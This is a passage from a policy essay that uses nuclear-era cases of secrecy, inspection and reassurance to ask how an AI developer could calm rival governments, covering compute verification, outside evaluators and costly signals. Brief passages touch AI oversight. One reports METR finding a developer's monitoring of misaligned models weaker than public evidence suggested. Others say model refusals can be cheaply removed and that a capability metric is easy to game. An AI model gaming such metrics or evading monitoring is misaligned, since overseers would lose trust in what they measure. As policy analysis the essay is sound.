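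The bombing made the remaining programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. The Belfer Center brief had warned 14 years earlier that strikes drive programmes underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in conflict again.

Openness might not have protected these sites. Israel bombed Osirak even though it was open and inspected. The attackers of June 2025 did spare Bushehr, a declared Iranian power reactor that uses Russian fuel, but probably in part because they feared spreading radiation. If Iran had declared Fordow before digging, it would have faced less anger in 2009, but it would also have shown Israel a construction site that ordinary bombs could destroy. Secrecy gave Iran time to finish the tunnels, which protected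 the plant for much longer than the secrecy did.

### When did hiding help?

| What was hidden | Could the rival detect it? | Could the rival strike? | What followed discovery or suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes, from 1941, through spies | No | A Soviet bomb programme |
| Date of the Soviet bomb | No | Yes, at the risk of a world war | A faster arms race |
| Iraqi enrichment, 1981–91 | Hardly at all | Yes | Years of inspections and sanctions |
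| Iraq's lack of weapons, 2003 | Inspectors could not prove it | Yes, easily | Invasion |
| Israel's arsenal | Yes, from 1960 | Only with great risk | American visits, then acceptance |
| Syrian reactor | Yes, but late | Yes | Bombing within months |
| Fordow | Yes, before it was complete | Yes, but only the United States once the tunnels were finished | Sanctions, then bombing after 16 years |

These outcomes depended more on whether the rival could attack than on what it knew. Soviet leaders knew about the Manhattan Project for years but could not use force to stop it. Outside wartime, the states attacked were Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons or could do comparable harm to the attacker. Hiding a programme could greatly help a state in that position, as it helped Iraq in the 1980s. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so each already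 has most of the protection from open attack that secrecy gave Iraq. Secrecy could still protect them from sabotage, which was also Israel's first choice against Iraq.

The consequences of discovery depended heavily on timing. Israel found the Syrian reactor before it was working, when one raid could end the project. The United States discovered the Soviet bomb only after it had exploded. The Soviet Union had finished before anyone could stop it, which is the prospect that tempts the target in Debs and Monteiro's model.

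Iraq's lies about its weapons programmes, exposed in 1991 and 1995, contributed to the invasion of 2003, by which time the weapons were gone. Israel also misled American inspectors but suffered no lasting punishment, because the US government was friendly and eventually preferred not to know. An AI developer hiding its progress from a hostile government should expect to be treated more like Iraq than Israel.

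### The secrets nobody found

We know about all these cases because somebody discovered or revealed the secret. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President de Klerk disclosed them to parliament in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected the programme, but its full history might have stayed uncertain without his announcement. Iraq's enrichment programme became fully known only because Saddam lost a war he had started for other reasons.

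The record includes only the hidden programmes that were found out, which makes hiding look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 20 states had hidden programmes, ten were found out, and rivals attacked four of those ten. The attack rate would be 40 percent among known cases but 20 percent among all cases. Bas and Coe's attack rates have the same problem because they rely on American intelligence estimates, which leave out any programme the agencies missed. Some sabotage must also have passed for accidents and gone uncounted, which pushes the attack rate the other way.

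Even a complete record of hidden nuclear programmes would be an imperfect guide to AI. Making bomb material requires specialised facilities and leaves traces that last for decades, which is why the Iraqis removed the topsoil at Rashdiya. An AI developer needs chips that thousands of ordinary businesses also use, and a model leaves no such physical traces. To prove that it had given up a dangerous system, a government would have to show that no copy survived anywhere. That would be harder than proving it had given up a nuclear programme, which Iraq failed to do.

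A nuclear programme also takes years, which gives rivals time to discover it and to try sanctions or diplomacy before attacking. Israel got its first hints of Iraq's enrichment programme eight years after the raid on Osirak, and Fordow was bombed nearly 16 years after it was exposed. In an intelligence explosion lasting a few months, a developer would need to keep its secret for only a fraction of that time. A rival that found out would have to decide quickly whether to attack, and would not have years to try sanctions and negotiation first.

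## Did openness calm the nuclear rivals?

A government can spare a rival that hurried decision by not keeping the secret. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged governments to be open about it. American and Soviet leaders rejected his proposal but later tried parts of it, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes because new cameras had made secrecy difficult.

### Bohr's open world

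Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the American-British bomb project when he reached England. He later printed long extracts from his memoranda in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He argued that any large industrial country would eventually be able to copy the project, because it was proving smaller than anyone had expected and scientists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material. The lasting danger of an arms race would then outweigh the benefit of a temporary lead. To prevent a secret race, states would have to open their laboratories, factories and military preparations to one another. Bohr thought no state would accept that without a guarantee of common security in return.

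He also thought the offer had to come early. While the bomb was unfinished, the Americans could ask Stalin how he would act if physics made such a weapon possible. Asking would reveal little, because physicists everywhere knew the outline of the subject. Once preparations were far advanced, the same approach would have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

Churchill received Bohr on 16 May 1944 and listened with obvious irritation. He thought the new weapon was just a bigger bomb that changed nothing in the principles of war, and he wanted Britain and America to keep it to themselves. Bohr had also recently received an invitation to Moscow from a Soviet physicist, which hurt his case. Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August, and promised to discuss the idea with Churchill. But when he and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in September, they agreed to keep the project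 completely secret and to have Bohr's activities investigated, in case he leaked information to the Russians.

Soviet spies had already reported the bomb project, so the refusal to approach Stalin mainly kept him from hearing an offer of an agreement. At Potsdam in July 1945, two weeks before Hiroshima, President Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. An earlier and fuller approach might still have failed. Bohr conceded that openness would demand bigger changes from countries that were building new societies in "temporary seclusion", a diplomatic reference to Stalin's Soviet Union.

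In March 1946 the US government published a plan that partly matched Bohr's idea. Consultants led by David Lilienthal had written it for a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. An international authority would own or run the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and its staff would work in every country that had them. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police such plants if governments ran them. But if only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out its purpose. AI data centres pose the same problem, because outsiders cannot judge their purpose from their size.

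Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June, with punishments that no state could veto. The talks had deadlocked by the end of the year, largely over which step should come first. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, so inspectors would map Soviet industry while the United States was still the only country that could destroy it with atomic weapons. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, which meant the Americans would have to disarm before they could check whether anyone else was building one.

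Bohr concluded that openness had to come before an agreement on weapons. In May 1948 he urged the American secretary of state to offer other countries access to any information they wanted, provided they did the same. In a 1964 passage quoted by the blogger johnw, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that Bohr wanted anything that might threaten the world's security to be open, but made an exception for privacy because people need room to correct their mistakes. Bohr published his open letter on 9 June 1950, 16 days before North Korea invaded the South. The letter did not appear in Russian until 1985, when Suvorov introduced it in a Soviet physics journal.

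Bohr expected the offer to do good even if Moscow turned it down, because a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. This is the weakest step in his argument, since a government may refuse because it is weak and afraid to show it, not only because it is planning aggression.

### Open Skies and the missile gap

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that neither could prepare a surprise attack unseen. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed the proposal, known as Open Skies, as espionage. The exchange would have been uneven, since Soviet diplomats could already learn a good deal about American bases from maps and newspapers.

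Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei (1999) gives a different reason for the refusal. He recalls that his father did not object to the idea itself but feared that the flights would show the Americans how weak the Soviet Union was, and that they might then launch a preventive strike. This is a son's memory, published 44 years later, but the fear is easy to understand. By his figures, the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956, and the United States had nearly 11 times as many.

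Khrushchev hid this weakness and boasted of strength. On a visit to England in 1956, he cheerfully told his hosts how many warheads it would take to wipe out their island, and that he had plenty. In November 1957, a few weeks after the first Sputnik launch, he told an American reporter that nobody could stop his missiles and challenged the United States to a rocket-shooting match, as Time reported. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. CIA analysts accepted that claim as fact in a paper that June, according to a CIA history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

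American forecasts had begun to exceed what the evidence supported before these boasts. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 heavy bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. By the next year the official forecast was 500 within four or five years. CIA economists then noticed from the bombers' tail numbers that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. After Sputnik, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint, the analysts dropped the bomber forecast but kept the number 500 and applied it to missiles. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared estimates from two different years for the White House. The forecast of heavy bombers for 1960 had fallen from 400–600 to 100–200, while the new estimate was that the Soviet Union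 could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1962, or possibly 1961.

Later estimates were lower but still far too high. The table compares the forecasts that American agencies approved in February 1960 with the launcher counts that analysts established afterwards.

| Date | Soviet launchers, later count | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
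| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

By August 1960, US intelligence agencies could not agree on how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gave forecasts of 200, 400 and 700. The agencies could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range, so they relied partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. The Air Force, whose missile budget depended on the threat, chose 700, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, chose 200.

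U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to settle the argument. Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, and the flights ended. That August an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which had more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

Broad coverage mattered because the analysts had to show that missiles were absent. If the main forecast for mid-1961 had been right, and each launch complex had eight launchers, there would have been about 20 complexes. If these were scattered evenly over the likely areas, an aircraft that photographed a tenth of those areas would have had about a 12 percent chance of missing all 20, so finding nothing would have proved little. By September 1961 the analysts had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas and knew of five confirmed or possible complexes. If there had been 20, the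 chance of finding so few with half the area covered would have been about 2 percent.

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, but its new forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125, was close to the later count of 91. The Air Force dissented and put the 1961 number at about 50.

The American build-up was already under way. In March, Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, had asked for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of 19, and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. He called the extra capacity insurance against "great uncertainties as to the future capabilities of others". Yet Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told WGBH that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March that the missile gap was in America's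 favour. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that when he let this slip to reporters, Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for a rerun of the election.

Ignorance therefore explains only part of the build-up, which continued after the gap disappeared. In a 1967 speech, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 on Polaris submarines, and said security depended on planning for a "worst plausible case". He also conceded the United States would have needed fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans.

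Secrecy had let a weak Soviet Union look strong, whereas an AI developer hiding a breakthrough would look weaker than it was. Secrecy may have protected Khrushchev for a few years, but his boasts gave the Americans a reason to build missiles faster than he could. He also had some reason to fear a preventive strike. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a small surprise attack that might destroy the Soviet nuclear forces capable of reaching the United States. Kennedy did not order it, and one argument against it was that a few surviving weapons could still kill millions of Americans.

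In October Gilpatric announced that the United States was ahead. This reassured Americans but left Khrushchev worse off, because his rival now knew he was weak and was saying so publicly. The next year Khrushchev sent some of his hundreds of medium-range missiles to Cuba. Historians count the exposure of his weakness among his reasons.

### What the satellites changed

Soviet diplomats at first wanted to ban spying from space, but they dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could check the other with its "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. Each also promised not to interfere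 with those means or deliberately hide its forces from them. Brezhnev thus accepted American photography of the whole country, which his predecessor, Khrushchev, had refused in 1955 when he rejected Open Skies.

In 1961 the Soviet Union had a handful of unprotected launch sites, so good photographs could show an attacker almost all the targets. By 1972 it had about 1,500 long-range missiles on land, many of them in hardened silos. It also had missiles on submarines, which satellites could not follow. The Americans could count the silos but could not expect to destroy the whole force in a surprise attack. Neither side could easily have stopped the other's satellites, so the agreements partly recognised surveillance that was already happening.

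The negotiators set limits on things that satellites could count. A photograph shows a silo but not how many warheads sit on the missile inside, and the agreement set no limit on warheads. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile in the following years. An agreement that counted AI data centres would have the same weakness, because a developer could get much more from each one.

Satellites also made cheating riskier. In 1983 they revealed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government let American congressmen visit the site in 1987 and admitted the violation in 1989. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, a scientific adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, with opening Soviet nuclear and missile defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and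 1989. Von Hippel argues that this helped end the arms race. He had worked with Velikhov, and Gorbachev was changing much else at the time, so it is hard to tell how much openness achieved by itself.

### The renunciation that Moscow did not believe

Bohr's letter also warned that medical science had created ways to kill on a terrifying scale. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stocks destroyed. In April 1972, a month before the missile agreements, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections.

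The Soviet Union then expanded its secret programme into the largest in history. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were continuing their programme in secret.

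Soviet officials had little evidence against that assumption. A laboratory that develops vaccines against anthrax looks much like one that develops anthrax as a weapon, and the United States openly continued its defensive research. In the 1960s, American double agents had also passed Moscow false information about secret weapons work. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff thought this deception may have helped convince Soviet officials that Nixon was lying.

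An example with invented numbers shows why the announcement did so little to reduce suspicion. Suppose a Soviet analyst initially thought there was a 70 percent chance that the United States would keep a secret programme. An honest government would certainly announce that it was giving up the weapons, but a dishonest one would perhaps do so 90 percent of the time. Hearing the announcement would therefore lower the analyst's suspicion only to 68 percent. If inspectors had then searched and found nothing, it would have fallen to 30 percent, assuming they would miss a hidden programme one time in five.

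Alibek finally had a chance to look in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He concluded that the programme really had ended, as Nixon had announced 22 years earlier.

The disbelief may not have caused the Soviet expansion. Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic research and could get it by promising the army new weapons, and a ban without inspections gave the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead of a rival that obeyed it. Some of the people involved may have believed the Americans were cheating because that justified work they already wanted to do. Either way, Nixon's announcement did not restrain the Soviet programme, and the convention gave the United States no way to find it. American officials suspected a violation after anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed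 bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

### What states choose to show

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities voluntarily. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Green and Long study this choice during long periods of peacetime competition. A secret capability cannot impress a rival, but a rival that learns of it may find a way to defeat it. Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival could develop countermeasures.

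The US Navy could let Moscow know in the 1980s that it would hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war, because submarines are hard to replace or make much quieter quickly. A method of jamming one radio system is riskier to reveal, because the enemy can change the radio. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses another risk of revealing a capability, which is that the technology will spread.

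Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview fits Green and Long's reasoning fairly well. Anthropic advertised the model's general ability to find software flaws, which is hard for a rival to counter. A particular flaw is useless to an attacker once someone repairs it, so a government that wanted to use one would keep it secret. But Green and Long are explaining how states gain political advantage from their strength, not how they calm a rival.

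The missile agreements of 1972 calmed the rivals more than most other attempts at openness because each government could count the other's launchers by satellite rather than trust an announcement, as Moscow had to in 1969. The counting also did not expose either side to a disarming attack, which Khrushchev feared from Open Skies and Stalin's diplomats could expect from inspections in 1946. The satellite evidence was also fairly reassuring, because neither country was close to being able to destroy the other's forces in one blow.

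That last condition is the hardest for an AI developer to meet, because it depends on how fast its research is actually going. A developer whose research is going at an ordinary pace can reassure rivals if it finds a safe way for them to check. If the invented company gave rivals reliable evidence that its experiments now take three days instead of a month, it would expose its data centres to attack no more than satellite pictures already do, but it would confirm what those rivals fear.

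## Can a developer reassure rivals without giving away its secrets?

A developer with nothing alarming to hide may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A foreign engineer checking that a data centre serves ordinary customers could also learn how its cooling works, which would help a saboteur, and how the company trains its models, which would help a competitor. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security tradeoff and argue that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

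### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect it. It refuses because the inspectors would see other things too. For an agreement to work, inspections must catch enough cheating to deter it without teaching the inspecting state so much that it would do better to break the agreement and attack.

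A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose an agreement saves two states a total of 10 compared with an arms race, and the inspecting state can give the other up to 10 as a reward for complying. The other state would spend 1 to build the weapon secretly, with a 10 percent chance of finishing before the next inspection and gaining 60. Cheating therefore has an expected gain of 5, before counting any lost reward. The cheater loses its reward if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds, because everyone then finds out. With the full 10 as the reward, inspectors must catch about 44 percent of unfinished attempts to deter cheating.

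If inspectors accidentally learn enough for their government to gain 2 by attacking, that government will honor the agreement only if it gets at least 2 of the savings. That leaves 8 for the reward, and inspectors must then catch 58 percent of cheating to deter it. If they learn enough for their government to gain 7 by attacking, the reward falls to 3, which is too small to deter cheating worth 5 even if inspectors catch every case.

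Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure that Germany remained inferior. The great powers still limited battleships, which spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

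The tradeoff is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and economies use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's army. Drones and cyber weapons are widely used, and it is also hard to tell whether their use is military or civilian. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" because states have almost never agreed on limits for such technologies.

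The same two researchers put AI in the dead zone in an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and details of how the models are used, which states would refuse to reveal. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI easier to recognise, for example with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. This might help a rival count AI-guided weapons, but it would do little to reassure rivals of the invented company, which has built no weapon and frightens them because of what its faster research could produce.

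Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence than about AI in general. They expect a project to build it to need the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work, and they point out that no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. A state could also keep the chips that train it separate from those that run military AI. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder. Their argument fits a separate government project much better than a company that automates its research in the same data centres that serve its customers.

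### Do both sides want to stop?

Katzke and Futerman also think inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect, because they believe neither the United States nor China would want to race if it could trust the other not to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each therefore prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. They call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

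If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, a state expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better once *q* exceeds about 11 percent, so even a weak inspection system might provide enough confidence. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 and racing together 5, each state would need to be more than 83 percent sure that the other would hold back.

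Another of their examples shows why a state might race despite the danger. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, the United States would hold back instead.

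All this depends on what leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival and understand the dangers. An official who puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent, or who wants dominance for its own sake, is not in a trust dilemma and would use better inspections only to learn how the race was going.

Political change may therefore matter as much as better inspection methods. In her 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or domestic unrest can make agreements possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the second kind. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects both countries to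 change leaders before anyone builds AGI, and warns against assuming that their current hostility will last.

### What would a rival need to know?

A frightened government may want to know how capable a system is, what its developer is using it for, or what the developer's own government intends to do with it. Evidence on one of these questions may be useless for the others.

A developer can more easily prove that its model has a capability than that it lacks one. Anthropic could show that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis by publishing the proof, which outsiders checked without the model. No such publication could show that Claude was incapable of something more dangerous, or that Anthropic had no better model. Because an achievement establishes only the minimum a developer can do, it doesn't settle a rival's concern about the maximum.

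Patell and Guest argue that to prove it is harmless, a developer must show that its known systems lack either the ability or the inclination to help subjugate another country, and that there are no unknown systems. To check the second claim, a rival might have to track large amounts of computing power across the developer's whole country.

How a company is using its chips at a given moment is easier to observe, but the company can move them from serving customers to research overnight. A rival cannot observe intent directly and has to infer it from what a government says and does, and from what that government has made difficult for itself to do.

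| Option | What a foreign state could learn | Who can check it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing milestones without methods | The least the system can do | Anyone, for results such as proofs | Rivals learn that the goal is reachable |
| Outside assessors inside companies | Some capability, use and safety practice | The assessors | Leaks and embarrassing findings |
| A common capability measure | Level and pace | Outsiders, if they can run the test | It may reveal a sudden acceleration |
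| Incident reports and safety frameworks | Accidents and planned precautions | Domestic regulators | Fines and bad publicity |
| Agreed verification of computing | Scale and type of use | Inspectors from both sides | Exposure of methods and sites |
| Talks between governments | Stated intent | Nobody directly | Empty promises |

### What could a foreign government learn from existing disclosures?

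Most current disclosures are for investors, customers, the domestic public or regulators. Mueller advises a country leading the race not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it. Announcing milestones without the methods protects some secrets, but it may give a foreign ministry a more frightening picture than the engineers have.

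Outside assessors can correct some of this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six members of METR's staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. A month later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

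METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows what an outside reviewer can learn from unpublished material. METR agreed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A rival might find the claim that capabilities were limited more reassuring from METR than from Anthropic, because METR also criticised the company.

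But METR was judging whether the models might cause a disaster by themselves, and a foreign government also fears what people might do with them. China has little reason to trust an American non-profit, and it may suspect that the redactions cover whatever it most needs to know. China would find assessors chosen by both governments more convincing, but using them would bring back the problem of inspectors learning secrets by accident.

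Developers could reveal less about their methods by using a common measure of capability. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits, changing over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A company can publish its model's perplexity without explaining how it achieved that score.

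Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A developer could then make its models much more capable without the agreed number showing it, and a suspicious rival would expect it to do so.

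OpenAI had already given outsiders some material for such calculations in November, when it published a record of how well its models predicted its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the models' prediction errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR did not need OpenAI's secret methods to detect this alarming acceleration, and a foreign intelligence agency could make the same calculation. Because the code is private, a rival that suspected OpenAI of understating its progress could not run the test itself.

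Disclosure laws reveal less. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains that California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From the start of 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Foreign governments can read the published frameworks, but the incident reports go to officials. A rival can learn from a framework what precautions a company plans to take when a model becomes dangerous, but not how close its unreleased models are to that point. Chan and colleagues found that existing rules also do not adequately cover AI that speeds up a company's own research.

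### Arrangements meant for a rival

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement designed for rival governments. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

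Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the monitoring. The United States and China would also run their own checks, so neither would have to rely on an international agency.

Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence could lead to human extinction. A government that shares that fear might accept them too, but the agreement would be useless to one that only wants to calm a rival while it continues to build, because the agreement would require it to stop.

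Talks between governments require far less disclosure. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check whether the other keeps that promise. Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", since an aggressive government can offer them as easily as a restrained one.

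They still see some value in regular talks. Officials can find out whether their reassurances are working and whether the other side is considering an attack. They can also renew promises that would otherwise seem out of date and negotiate stronger commitments.

### Can a state promise not to use its advantage?

Patell and Guest focus on intent, asking how the United States could show that it would not threaten a rival's survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call this strategy restraint. The United States could continue developing AI, but it would have to make a promise that a rival would still believe once the balance of power had changed.

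A government can make a promise believable with a costly signal, an action whose cost helps to distinguish a sincere government from an insincere one or gives the government a reason to keep its word. An upfront payment can fail to do this. Suppose that dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 20 in a preventive war. The aggressive government would pay up to 70 now to avoid the war and go on to dominate, while the restrained one would pay only up to 20. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Payments spread over future years have the same flaw.

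A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its commitment is more promising, because a restrained government expects never to face it. In this example, the penalty has to be at least 50. The usual penalty is loss of reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a commitment to an adversary, and a dominant country would care less about foreign opinion.

Patell and Guest therefore consider placing assets with a third party. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

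A large power shift could make even this penalty too small, for instance if AI made dominance worth 500 instead of 50. An aggressive United States might also use its new power to take the chips back, although it would have to deal with the host and the rival at once.

The alternative, called a foreclosure guarantee, is an action that makes the feared attack difficult or impossible. For example, a developer could build AI that refused to help subjugate another country, or a government could build weapons that fired only after an enemy attack. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's files can cheaply remove its refusals. Ordinary scientific work by AI could also lead to new weapons. Even a system that refused reliably might help build a successor that didn't, and forcing every successor to follow the same rule could leave people unable to correct a mistake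 in that rule.

Changing intentions are a separate problem. Let *p* be the chance that a government that is restrained today becomes aggressive by the time it has the advantage, *c* the cost of war to the rival, and *V* what the rival would lose if the stronger state subjugated it. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from attacking only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If the rival would lose 20 units from war and 100 from subjugation, it will tolerate at most a 20 percent chance that American intentions will change. Over several elections, the chance could easily be higher than that.

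The formula assumes that the United States is certain to get the advantage. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the United States is on course to get it. The rival then puts the chance of a US advantage at 25 percent and will tolerate up to an 80 percent chance of aggression, because 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 is again 20. Patell and Guest therefore think that modest measures could be enough in practice. The promise also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

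Their more modest proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more control over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. But they note that new rules for weapons derived from AI could persuade a rival that such weapons were on the way.

### Living with a rival who is not reassured

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI progress. Neither would have to reveal its best system to do so. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for such promises to work alone, so he adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all protection against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

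Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies even less on trust, because it would make the United States resilient without trying to win the race or slow it down. American leaders confident in that resilience would have less reason to attack a Chinese project in desperation.

That confidence does not automatically extend to China. China is calmer only if it can protect itself too, and it may now be reassured by the option of sabotaging an American project as a last resort, which American protection removes. Mueller writes that a country cannot maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures others. He adds that backup systems and better ways of tracing attacks threaten nobody, so a country could start with those.

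### Does candour make a frightening system less frightening?

The main objection to all these schemes is that a truthful report can still alarm a rival. In the earlier example, the rival would tolerate up to an 80 percent chance of American aggression because it saw only a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage was possible and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one. Suppose the invented company now proves that its experiments take three days instead of a month, and the rival raises both estimates to 90 percent. It would then tolerate only about a 25 percent chance of aggression. If it had put the actual chance at 60 percent, it would have been prepared to wait before the report but would now prefer to attack.

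One argument for disclosure is that the rival may already know about the developer's progress. If its spies have read the developer's messages, what they learned has already damaged the rival's confidence, and silence withholds only the information that might reassure it, such as what safeguards the system has.

A state can also give a rival something to lose. Mueller thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well. If access to American AI and the medicines it helps discover raised the rival's cost of war from 20 to 40, the rival in the example would tolerate an almost 50 percent chance of aggression after the announcement, instead of 25 percent. That would still not be enough for a rival that put the chance at 60 percent, but a stronger promise of restraint might lower its estimate enough.

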